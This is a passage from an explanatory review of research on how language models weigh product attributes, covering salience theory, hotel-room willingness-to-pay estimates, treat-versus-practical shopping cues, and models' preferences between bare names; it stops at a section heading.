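# How language models weigh unusual attributes when choosing between options

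## What it means for an attribute to stand out, and to count for too much

Multi-attribute choice is choice between options that differ on several features, such as price, quality and warranty. Shoppers comparing laptops, recruiters reading applications and firms looking for a supplier all make such choices. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of them for people. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, compares products, fills carts and places routine orders. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) analyse a market of this sort mathematically. They assume that human shoppers overweight whichever attribute stands out, price or quality, while an AI agent picks the best product for its user. The assumption about the agent is convenient, and experiments on language models can test it.

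The plain model of a multi-attribute choice is a weighted sum:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an option's value on one attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and the option with the highest u is chosen. A weight therefore measures how much a change in its attribute affects the choice. Price has a negative weight. The weights in this model are fixed, so a dollar of price counts the same whatever other options are available. Much of the literature on human choice is about people whose weights change with the options available.

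Overweighting means giving an attribute more influence than it should have under a stated benchmark, such as the user's own criteria. The benchmark is needed to tell overweighting from an ordinary preference, since a shopper who pays a lot for a long warranty may simply want one.

Whatever weight a language model puts on an attribute such as price comes out of its training. The weight isn't written in any line of code, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, largely by having it imitate good answers and by rewarding the better ones. For each token, the model's attention mechanism computes how much information to draw from the tokens before it. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov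 (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, call this mechanism a natural analogue of human attention. The shared word can be a bit misleading, because an attribute's weight is its effect on the final choice. The attention mechanism runs many times in every layer, and a token that scores high in one of those places may have little effect on the answer.

### Four ways of standing out

Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) review the psychology and name three sources of it: contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to what a person remembers, and prominence, or how easy something is to see or recall. Their example of contrast is a red jacket among black tuxedos at a cocktail party. A guest notices the jacket even when looking for a drink.

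When the options are written descriptions, one can stand out by having an extreme value on an attribute they all share, as when one laptop costs $1,900 and the others cost about $900. It can also stand out by having a feature the others lack, such as a stylus. Both depend on the set of options, so adding a second $1,900 laptop, or a second one with a stylus, would make the original stand out much less.

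Vivid wording is concrete, striking or elaborate language, whatever the facts it describes. Adding "with evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant" to "access to the hotel club" makes the description more vivid, but it also adds information, which is the usual problem with testing vividness. A clean test changes the wording but not the facts. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) did this for framing, a close relative of vividness, by comparing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The return rate is 10% either way, so a preference between the two can only come from the phrasing.

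The last case is an odd name, such as an invented, hard-to-pronounce name for a laptop maker. The contrast need not come from the other options. A person finds the name strange compared with the brand names they have seen over a lifetime. A language model's closest equivalent to that experience is its training text, so a name can be odd relative to that text even if it is the only name in the prompt.

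Familiarity, meaning how well a model knows a name from its training text, has to be kept separate from all four. Familiar names are often ordinary ones, but almost everyone knows the strange-looking name Häagen-Dazs, and a company nobody has heard of can have an ordinary name. Familiarity can also attract attention by itself. Bordalo and colleagues, for example, count a heavily advertised product as prominent in the buyer's mind. Familiarity also carries information, since a brand that appears in thousands of reviews has a reputation, good or bad, that an invented brand lacks. So if a model picks a famous brand over an invented one in an experiment, it may be favoring the known name, avoiding the strange one, or making a sensible guess about quality. Familiarity can also confound tests of the other three cases, for example when the laptop with the extreme price is also the famous one. Sun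 and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving brand names out of their product descriptions.

### Salience theory and the wine example

The best-known formal account of how standing out changes a choice is salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, worked out for consumer products. A product has a quality q and a price p, both in dollars, and an undistorted buyer values it at q − p. The theory then compares each attribute with its average across the options on offer. If a is the product's value on the attribute, the salience of that attribute is

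|a − mean| / (a + mean)

The formula combines two facts about perception. Salience grows as a value moves away from the average, and it shrinks when all the values rise together, so a $10 difference is easier to notice between cheap things than between expensive ones. Other formulas share these properties, and the paper uses this one as a convenient example.

For each product, the buyer ranks the two attributes by salience and discounts the less salient one. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets the discount. The salient attribute gets the weight 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). The weights always add up to 2, so putting more weight on price means putting less on quality. At δ = 1, the weights are equal and there is no distortion. As δ approaches 0, the buyer considers only the more salient attribute.

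A buyer might value a French syrah at 30 and an Australian shiraz at 20. In a shop, they cost 20 and 10. A restaurant adds 40 to each price, making them 60 and 50.

| Place and wine | Quality | Price | Quality minus price | Salience of quality | Salience of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, French | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Shop, Australian | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Restaurant, French | 30 | 60 | −30 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
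| Restaurant, Australian | 20 | 50 | −30 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The two wines' unweighted values tie in both places. They are negative in the restaurant because this version of the example leaves out the option of not buying. Price is more salient for both wines in the shop, and quality is more salient for both in the restaurant. With δ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the more salient attribute gets a weight of 4/3 and the other gets 2/3. In the shop, the French wine scores 20 − 26.7 = −6.7 and the Australian scores 13.3 − 13.3 = 0, so the buyer takes the Australian. In the restaurant, the French wine scores 0 and the Australian scores −6.7, so the buyer takes the French. The wines and the price gap of 10 are the same in both places, and only the price level differs.

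For two options like these, a shortcut is to compare their ratios of quality to price, since the buyer chooses the option with the higher ratio. In the shop, the ratio is 2 for the Australian wine and 1.5 for the French one, so the buyer chooses the Australian. The French wine has the higher ratio in the restaurant, at 0.5 against 0.4.

The theory also explains the decoy effect. A decoy is an option clearly worse than one of its rivals, and adding it makes that rival look better and sell more. Suppose the shop stocks a third wine with quality 30 and price 30. Nobody should want it, since the French wine is just as good for 20. But it raises the average price to 20, the same as the French wine's, so the French wine's quality now stands out instead of its price. With δ = 0.5, the French wine now scores 26.7 and the Australian still scores 0, which reverses the choice. Bordalo and colleagues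 predict that this works mainly in favour of expensive, high-quality options, and they cite a survey of decoy experiments that found the same asymmetry. In the related compromise effect, the added option is extreme instead of plainly inferior. Guo and colleagues describe how the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker and saw sales of its existing model rise. Researchers have since tested decoys on language models, including in choices between job applicants.

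Two other theories also let the options on offer change the weights, but they contradict each other. In both, an attribute's weight depends on its range, the gap between its highest and lowest value in the set. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume that a wider range attracts more attention, so the weight goes up. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, assume that a given difference looks smaller next to bigger ones, so the weight goes down. If a convenient flight costs $50 more, relative thinking predicts that the $50 counts for more when fares run from $400 to $450 than when they run from $200 to $800, and focusing predicts the opposite.

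Studies of people haven't clearly settled this. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products in a laboratory, and the results favoured relative thinking. Price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, and the average participant would pay about 17% more once a seemingly irrelevant option was added. Bushong and colleagues allow that both forces may operate, with relative thinking perhaps dominant when options differ on only two attributes. Anyone who calls a language model's weights "human-like" therefore needs to say which theory of human choice they mean. Sun and colleagues, for example, used a recent extension of salience theory and found the shifts in weight it predicts in only about a quarter of their combinations of model and context.

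These theories all concern attributes, but a whole option can also stand out, such as the only product on a page with a coloured background. *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving each option a utility and a separate salience, which advertising can raise. If all the options have the same utility, each one's probability of being chosen is its share of the total salience.

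Hasan and Trueblood (2024), in *The Role of Salience in Multialternative Multiattribute Choice*, tested this kind of conspicuousness on people. Ninety-six participants each made 232 hypothetical choices among three products, mostly laptops that differed in processor speed and memory. On many trials, one option appeared in a contrasting colour that gave no information about the product. Participants chose an option more often when it was coloured than when no option was, especially when they answered fast. But when the researchers fitted a model of the decision process to each person, they found that the colour gave an option a head start for only 25 of the 96. It made no detectable difference at the start for 67 and was a handicap for the other 4.

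### How researchers recover the weights

In a real market, better products tend to cost more, so it is hard to tell from purchases alone how quality and price each affect buyers' choices. The standard remedy is to invent the options and randomise their attributes. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this with hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They combined six features (view, floor, club access, minibar, a guest smartphone, cancellation terms) with five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, giving 480 possible rooms, and paired them at random into 240 choices. The language model had to answer only A or B. A cheap room was as likely to have a harbour view as an expensive one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the view from the effect of the price.

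The next step is a logit regression, which assumes that the chance of choosing A depends on the two weighted sums:

P(A) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B))

A computer then finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The raw weights have no natural unit, but dividing one by the weight on price turns it into money. The result is the willingness to pay, the extra price at which the chooser becomes indifferent to gaining the attribute. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the estimated weights were 1.94 on club access and −1.17 on price, with each attribute measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is about HK$566 for these prices and 0.5 for club access, a yes-or-no feature. Club access is therefore worth (1.94 / 0.5) ÷ (1.17 / 566), or roughly HK$1,870 a night.

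The method can fail. Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models, and found that they often chose the first option regardless of its content, or had a positive weight on price, which implies a preference for higher prices. The researchers excluded those models from the results. The usual check for a bias toward the first option is to ask each question again with A and B swapped.

Researchers can also report an effect in percentage points instead of money, as the rise in an option's share of choices when the feature is added. This is easier to read but depends on the starting share. In the logit formula, an advantage of 1 takes an option from 50% to 73%, but takes one already at 95% only to about 98%. Buecheler and colleagues had this problem when they matched pairs of products on price, rating and specifications, then added a sales message or some other short cue to one of them.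 In six of the cue conditions, the language model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time, so the six looked equally strong. They then raised the price of that product, by up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. By this measure, the six cues were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can use them instead of counting choices. Sun and colleagues ran their regression on the gap between the scores a model gave its two possible answers, and included a term for whether the context changed the model's sensitivity to price or quality. A context can make a model buy the premium product more often by changing the weight the model gives to price or quality, or just by making everything premium more attractive. The extra term can distinguish between these two effects.

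Randomised designs, which social scientists call conjoint experiments, have a weakness if salience theory is right. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) applies the theory to them. Under the theory, the attribute with the greatest contrast between two profiles keeps its full weight, and each one further down the ranking is discounted more heavily. Random pairing produces many stark contrasts, so the recovered weights may be a poor guide to choices between similar options. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) writes salience, focusing and relative thinking as competing versions of the logit model. In the focusing version, each attribute is multiplied by the gap between the options raised to a power θ, and θ = 0 gives the plain weighted sum. An experimenter can check for shifts in the weights by fitting all the versions to the same choices and seeing which does best.

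### Four benchmarks for "too much"

The most direct benchmark is the user's stated rule. If someone asks for the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory and the model picks a more expensive one because it comes with a leather sleeve, that is an error by the user's own rule. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) used this kind of benchmark with models that read images of shop shelves. When the request named a specific need that only one product met, three commercial models picked that product on 90% to 96% of the shelves, compared with 8% expected by chance. But people rarely state a full rule. A request for "good value for money", for example, doesn't specify how much weight each attribute should get.

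An attribute can also be irrelevant by construction, so that any weight on it is too much. The same experiments labeled products with letters, and the letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8 compared with an average letter in the same position. That would raise an 8% chance to between 17% and 43%. But when the request named a specific need, the models kept choosing the right product under every label. A cue that strongly affects open-ended choices can therefore be nearly harmless when the user states a specific need, so a single figure can't describe its strength.

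Few cues on real shopping pages are irrelevant in this strict sense. A line such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" might be true and informative about the product. Buecheler and colleagues note that the price they put on a cue measures its influence but does not by itself show that the influence is irrational.

The third benchmark is a human sample. Reusens and colleagues took their hotel features from an earlier study of guests in Hong Kong, so they could compare the models' valuations with those of real people. They use the human figures as a scale for judging size and direction, not as the right answers, which seems correct. The benchmark also depends on which people are used, since business guests valued club access at HK$513 and leisure guests at HK$411. The wine example shows a deeper problem. If people overweight whatever stands out, a model that matches them makes the same mistake,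 and a model that differs from them may be doing better.

The last benchmark is how much weight the same model gives an attribute in other settings. Cutting the breakfast, the cocktails and the panoramic restaurant from the description of the hotel club lowered Llama's valuation from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Part of that drop could be reasonable, because the shorter text left out some facts. But hotel clubs normally offer similar things, so a fall of more than half suggests that the length of the description also affected the valuation.

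Weights can also differ between settings for good reasons. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, models told to shop on a budget bought less of a product when its price rose, which is what a user on a budget would want. Some apparent differences come only from the units. Decision analysts often rescale each attribute so that the worst option on offer scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight then represents the value of going from worst to best, so it should be larger when prices span $600 than when they span $50. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested whether people's weights follow this rule, and found that they did not when people rated the importance of each attribute directly. Comparing a model's weights across sets of options therefore requires weights per dollar or per star of rating, which should stay the same when only the other options change.

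## Price, quality and hotel rooms: two measurements of attribute weights

Two studies from 2026 measured attribute weights. Sun and colleagues kept pairs of products the same and changed the buying situation. Reusens and colleagues worked out how much language models would pay for each feature of a hotel room, including an unusual one, a smartphone for the guest to use.

### Treats and practical purchases

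Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, propose that people first work out what kind of problem they face by matching it to problems they have solved before, and that this match determines which attributes they pay attention to. Jam in a plain jar in a supermarket aisle looks like a staple, so the shopper thinks about price. When the same jam is in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, it looks like food to enjoy, so the shopper thinks about quality. Sun and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way. The economist Andrei Shleifer is an author of both papers.

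The theory predicts that more people will choose the premium jam in a treat setting, and that they will do so because price counts for less and quality for more. The language models mostly met the first prediction but not the second.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury. Each question offered two neighbouring versions, such as a graphite fishing reel at $29.99 and an aluminium one at $69.99, with descriptions of about the same length. The premium version typically cost a little over twice as much. Showing each product's four pairs in both orders gave 800 questions. GPT 5.4 scored the quality of every description from 0 to 100 without seeing the price.

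Each question began either with a plain statement that the user needed the product or with one of ten cues, arranged in five pairs. One cue in each pair suggested a treat and the other a practical purchase (Sun and colleagues call them hedonic and functional). For a chef's knife, the cues were roughly these:

| What the cue is about | Treat | Practical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | Old knife is worn, wants a replacement without overpaying |
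| Shop | Specialist kitchen shop with staff picks | Marketplace page sorted by price |
| Payment | Birthday gift card | Ordinary checking account |
| Justification | Small reward after a demanding project | Ordinary purchase with no special reason |
| Focus | What the knife would be like to use | Completing the purchase and comparing tradeoffs |

The researchers wrote 11 versions of each of 800 questions, one for each of the ten cues and one with the plain statement, for a total of 8,800. To measure the weights, they also multiplied the premium price by ten factors between one and two, and separately rewrote the premium description at five levels of quality. This brought the total to about 140,000 questions. They tested 12 models, from small open ones with 4 billion parameters to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

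The regression explains the gap between the score a model gives the premium answer and the score it gives the standard one. Leaving out the controls for the pair of products, the type of cue and the order of the options, it is

gap = β_H·Treat + β_R·log r + β_HR·(Treat × log r)

Treat is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a practical one. In the price sweep, r is the factor by which the researchers multiplied the premium option's price. In the quality sweep, it is the ratio of the two quality scores. β_R is the model's sensitivity to price or quality under a practical cue, and β_H is the general lift that a treat cue gives the premium option. The key term, β_HR, measures how much the treat cue changes the model's sensitivity to price or quality.

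Suppose β_R is −2 for price and β_HR is 0.5. Doubling the premium price would then lower the gap by 1.39 under a practical cue, but by only 1.04 under a treat cue. For quality, β_R is positive, so a positive β_HR makes quality count for more under a treat cue. The theory therefore predicts a positive β_HR in both sweeps.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often after treat cues than after practical ones, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so. Justification cues had the largest effect: the treat version raised premium choices by 248% relative to the practical version. Payment cues had the smallest, at 36%. Most of the difference came from practical cues lowering the premium rate. With no cue, the models already leaned toward premium products, and their premium rate was 2.8 times closer to the treat rate than to the practical rate.

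Part of this is the models doing what the user wants. Two of the practical cues for the knife refer to price ("without overpaying" and "sorted by price"), although Sun and colleagues write that their cues never mention it. Judged by the user's own criteria, choosing the cheaper knife is correct for someone who doesn't want to overpay. But the justification cues had the largest effect and don't refer to price, so the price language can't be the whole explanation.

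The results for the weights were quite different. Answer scores weren't available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test covered ten models with five pairs of cues each, or 50 combinations. The treat cue made price count for less and quality count for more in only 26% of them, and did the opposite on both in 12%. If the cues had raised or lowered each sensitivity at random, about 25% would have matched the theory on both attributes, so 26% is hardly evidence for it.

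In the remaining 62%, the treat cue made a model either more or less sensitive to both price and quality. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, became more sensitive to both under the focus cue and less sensitive under the cue about the reason for shopping. This looks more like a change in how decisive the model is than a shift of weight from price to quality. The shop cues produced the predicted pattern in six of the ten models, and the cues about the reason for shopping produced it in none.

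The models' choices were otherwise sensible. Under both kinds of cue, every model was less likely to choose an option with a higher price and more likely to choose one with higher quality. Doubling the price ratio lowered premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44. Twofold differences in price were more common than twofold differences in quality, so these figures don't show that quality counts three times as much as price. Premium prices were often double the standard ones, but the average quality score rose from 30 for budget products to 55 for economy ones, and only from 85 to 90 between the top two tiers.

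If the weights don't shift as predicted, something else must explain the change in choices. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models sort purchases into kinds, as the theory says people do, but without the change in attention that should follow. To test the sorting, they put eight unanswered shopping questions about other products before a question with no cue. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight questions had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had treat cues. The test used seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

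The cues also had more effect on products that could be either a treat or a necessity than on clear cases such as dish soap or watercolour paints. That alone would be weak evidence, since a model that nearly always picks the premium paints can't pick them much more often. Answer scores have no such ceiling, and the cues changed them most when the model had been undecided without a cue. A fixed bonus for premium products would have changed the scores equally everywhere. Still, the result with eight earlier questions has a simpler explanation, which is that the model infers from eight questions about treats that this user likes treats.

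### Larger models and more reasoning

Sun and colleagues found that larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably less affected by context. Economists often attribute context effects in people to limited attention or effort, and if the same were true of language models, larger models and reasoning models should be affected less. The two larger Qwen 3 models responded less to the cues than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as much as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both run with reasoning on, showed larger effects than Qwen 3 32B.

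Turning on reasoning in the four Qwen models didn't reduce the effect of the cues on choices, and it increased the effect in the 8B and 14B models. Reasoning made all four models show the human pattern of weights, but only with the focus cue, which is almost an instruction about what to think about. The results for the other cues were inconsistent.

It isn't clear that a better model should be less sensitive to these cues. Someone who describes a purchase as a reward may well want the nicer version, and Sun and colleagues suggest the models may infer the user's wishes from the context. This would explain why the most capable models in their sample were the most sensitive.

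*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) largely avoids this problem. Kraishan gave seven models 30 short business scenarios covering six biases, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number mentioned before an estimate. The reasoning models' answers shifted more between versions than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was only about 3% of the answer scale and could easily be chance. The shifts also didn't reliably shrink as a model used more reasoning tokens. With only five scenarios per bias, the study could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 reasoning tokens even at the highest limit.

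The effect of model size may depend on the task. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Choosing between two knives is a matter of preference, so based on these results, a larger model might well choose more like a human shopper and make similar mistakes.

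None of these experiments directly tests the contrast effect in the wine example, where the buyer's weights changed because the price level did. Sun and colleagues' cues change the sentence before the options without changing the contrast between them. Bordalo and colleagues treat contrast as a separate source of salience that can change how a person sees the problem. The price sweep widens the price gap between the two products, but the regression estimates a single price sensitivity over the whole range, so it can't show whether price gets more weight as the gap grows.

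### What the features of a hotel room are worth

Reusens and colleagues varied the options themselves. From each model's 240 choices between random pairs of hotel rooms, they estimated these weights, in standard deviations of each attribute:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 0.53 | 0.32 | 3.09 |
| Higher floor | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| Club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
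| Wine and beer in the minibar | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.94 |
| Guest smartphone | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Refundable booking | 1.68 | 1.96 | 5.14 |
| Price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |

The weights can be compared within a column but not across columns. Gemini's are larger because the formula predicts its choices better, which scales up all its weights by the same factor. Dividing by the weight on price cancels that factor, so willingness to pay can be compared across columns.

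The researchers then swapped the two rooms in every question and repeated the estimates. Each cell below gives the estimates before and after the swap, in that order, in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
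| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

The last column comes from interviews with 808 guests at a Hong Kong hotel, each of whom made six choices between imaginary rooms. *Asymmetric preference in hotel room choice and implications on revenue management* (Masiero, Pan and Heo, 2016) analyses what appears to be the same survey and dates it to the spring of 2014. Adjusting the figures for inflation raises them by about 18%, which doesn't change the overall pattern.

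Some of the models' figures should not be taken literally. The most expensive room in the experiment cost only HK$1,600 more than the cheapest, so Llama's first figure for club access, HK$1,874, is an extrapolation. It means that club access outweighed any price difference between the rooms.

Telling the models about the user produced much stranger numbers. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's figure for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, because the formula divides by the weight on price, which was close to zero. Ignoring price is at least defensible when someone else is paying. When the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so there were no other weights to estimate. Showing the models three past choices in which the user had picked the expensive room also multiplied the figure for club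 access, by 6.4 for Llama and by about 10 for Gemini.

### The guest smartphone

Llama's value for the smartphone was nearly eight times the guests'. Averaged over the two orders, GPT-4o's value was 2.3 times the guests', and Gemini's was almost the same as theirs.

Llama's low weight on price raises all its money figures, but this explains only part of its excess. Comparing two features with each other removes price from the calculation, and Llama still differs from the guests. The guests gave the smartphone about three-quarters as much weight as wine and beer in the minibar, Gemini gave the two about equal weight, and Llama gave the smartphone about three times as much weight as the wine and beer.

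Llama may also be more sensitive to price than the measured weight suggests. Buecheler and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which changing a product's price also changed what the model assumed about features the prompt didn't mention. If Llama treats a high price as a sign of a better room, the assumed quality will offset the higher price and make Llama seem less sensitive to price than it is.

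A smartphone is an unusual thing for a hotel to offer. SCMP's *Hong Kong start-up Tink Labs ends Handy smartphone service* reports that the company supplied hotels with free handsets for guests, then withdrew the service from nearly all its markets. But according to Masiero and colleagues, every guest at the hotel they surveyed had the use of a smartphone, so it was ordinary to them. If Llama overweights features that are rare in its training text, that could explain the gap between its figure and the guests'.

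But the refundable booking casts doubt on this explanation. Refundable bookings are ordinary, yet all three models overvalued them by more than they did the smartphone, at 3.5 to 12 times the human figure. Gemini also read the same description of the smartphone as the other models, but valued the phone about as much as the guests did. And half of the rooms had a smartphone and half had club access, so the smartphone was no more distinctive than club access within the set of options.

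The models may instead have learned what hotels charge. Of the club, the refundable booking and the harbour view, all three models valued the club most and the view least, while the guests valued the view most and the refund least. Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation* gives the hotel's surcharges at the time, which follow the models' order: HK$980 for the club, HK$960 for a refundable booking and HK$400 for the view. This explanation is a hypothesis at best, because it rests on only three features at one hotel and the club surcharge covered facilities that the survey left out. It also can't be checked for the smartphone, which the hotel gave to everyone.

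Llama could have misread the offer as a smartphone to keep, which would be worth far more than HK$164. The prompt mentions an available smartphone with free calls and data in the same sentence as the free minibar, and doesn't say that the guest has to return it. Reusens and colleagues didn't test this reading, but they did reword the room descriptions in three ways. Llama's figures for the smartphone, the view and the club then varied widely, and some of its estimates were negative, so the HK$1,287 depends partly on how the prompt was worded. Gemini's figures varied much less.

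### Do longer descriptions get more weight?

Reusens and colleagues suggest that the value the models place on club access may be explained by the length of its description, which takes about 20 words to list the club's services. Cutting that list roughly halved the club's value for GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama. The researchers also lengthened the description of the harbour view, adding beautiful sunsets over the water and boats that belong to famous people. This nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama. Llama's value for the view would therefore rise from about HK$350 to over HK$1,400, well above the guests' HK$771.

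Description length doesn't explain the results for the smartphone or the refundable booking, because both descriptions are short. It is unlikely to fully explain the result for the club either, since Llama's figure with the shortened description, HK$864, was still about twice the human one.

In the original prompt, the list of club services appeared in both rooms, including the one where the user did not have access. Both options were therefore about equally long, so a preference for longer options can't explain the effect of the extra words. They must have made the difference between having access and not having it seem larger. In the test with the view, only the rooms facing the harbour got the extra text, so a preference for longer options could explain some of the increase.

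People show something similar to the club effect. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988), people weighed three objectives and gave significantly more weight to those that had been broken down into more detailed attributes. The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options, which is closer to what the language models did with the hotel rooms. So a guest who read the long description of the club might have valued it more too, and some of the gap between the models and the guests could come from differences in the text they saw.

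Other experiments suggest that extra words alone don't reliably help or hurt an option. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) lengthened the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 8B. This lowered accuracy much less consistently than adding more wrong answers did. Unlike those questions, a choice between hotel rooms has no correct answer, so wording may matter more in the hotel experiment.

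Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, studied recommenders that take a list of a user's past purchases and generate the name of the next product. They found that past purchases with longer descriptions drew more total attention and had more influence on the recommendation. But products with longer names were less likely to be recommended, because the model scores a name by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, and each extra token can only lower the total.

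The content of the added words probably matters more than their number. The longer text about the view is full of praise, and *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested praise separately, in descriptions of software tools that AI agents choose between. Adding several phrases of praise with no checkable claim made both models tested about 43 percentage points more likely to pick a tool. The longer text about the view also adds facts, and a room with a view of the sunset is better than one without. To isolate the effect of length, Reusens and colleagues would need an equally long but dull description of the view, such as one that states which direction the window faces and then rephrases it.

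## Odd names and option labels

Most of the changes to the hotel descriptions altered the facts as well as the wording. Names allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can rename an option without changing anything else about it. In the simplest case, the model chooses between two names that don't refer to anything, so any consistent preference must come from the names themselves.

### Choosing between bare names

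In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B which of two first names they preferred. The names were the 100 most common for each sex in the 2020 US census. The researchers arranged the 200 names in a random circle and paired neighbours, so each name appeared in exactly two of the 200 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders under 50 wordings of the question, making 20,000 comparisons. The researchers did the same with 200 numbers below 1,000 and with about 200 city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash had made up.

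For each feature, they counted how often the name with more of it won. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Feature of the name | Win rate across the five models | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| More rare letters (Q, X or V) | 68% to 97% | 6% |
| Starts with a vowel | 60% to 76% | 31% |
| More common among babies born in 2020 | 65% to 75% | over half |
| More common among babies born in 1960 | 34% to 42% | over half |
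| More common in the census overall | 45% to 52% | over half |

Rare letters had the highest win rates in the table and are the feature closest to an odd name, though even a common name like David counts because it contains a V. Only about 12 of the 200 pairs differed on this feature. Each name appeared in two pairs, so only about six names had a rare letter, and the models may have chosen those names for other reasons. The effect was statistically significant in only two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini.

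The city names provide a second test, with about 28 pairs that differed in how many rare letters they had. The name with more won 54% to 59% of the time, which wasn't significant in any of the four models tested.

The preference for fashionable names has better support. In every model, names common among babies born in 2020 tended to win and names common in 1960 tended to lose, while overall frequency in the census made no difference. All 200 names are so common that the models must have seen each one very often, so a little more familiarity may not matter. The effect of 2020 popularity also held up in new pairs that the researchers made as similar as possible in other respects. That check is only partly reassuring, because it also showed a strong preference for multiples of ten, which the models had ignored or avoided in the main experiment.

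The smaller effects are less certain. For comparison, the researchers ranked the names at random three times and used each ranking to pick a name from every pair. With one ranking, the softer-sounding name won 58% of the time, a statistically significant result by their test. The models chose the softer-sounding name 53% to 62% of the time. The preference in the paper's title, for soft sounds like "bouba" over sharp ones like "kiki", could therefore be partly luck, although it also appeared with the city names.

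Many of the supposedly invented cities had existing names, including Rome, Athens, Atlantis, Narnia and 18 places from the video game The Sims 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the ancient cities, the mythological places and the Sims places under nearly every wording. It disfavoured names based on medieval trades and on chess, such as Cooper's Barrel and Pawn's Opening. This looks like a preference for known places over strange ones, though length could be part of the reason, because many of the trade names are long and longer city names lost more often than they won in all four models.

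The models preferred the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time. They chose primes over other numbers in 60% to 73% of comparisons, a significant preference in three of the five models. Palindromes such as 484 look striking on the page, but the models chose them only 50% to 63% of the time, which wasn't a significant preference in any model.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked which name it would put first, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked the one that came first in the alphabet, which is a reasonable reading of the question. It is harder to explain why commands such as "Please identify your preferred option" favoured the first name listed in the prompt more than most questions did. Wording accounted for about 5% to 10% of the variation in outcomes for personal names and up to 20% for numbers. The win rates in the table average over all 50 wordings,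 including one that asked which name stood out.

None of these preferences is an error in itself, because the questions have no right answer. For example, *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) includes a test in which the model is told that four colour words are arbitrary labels with no meaning, then asked to choose one.

### Popularity and token count

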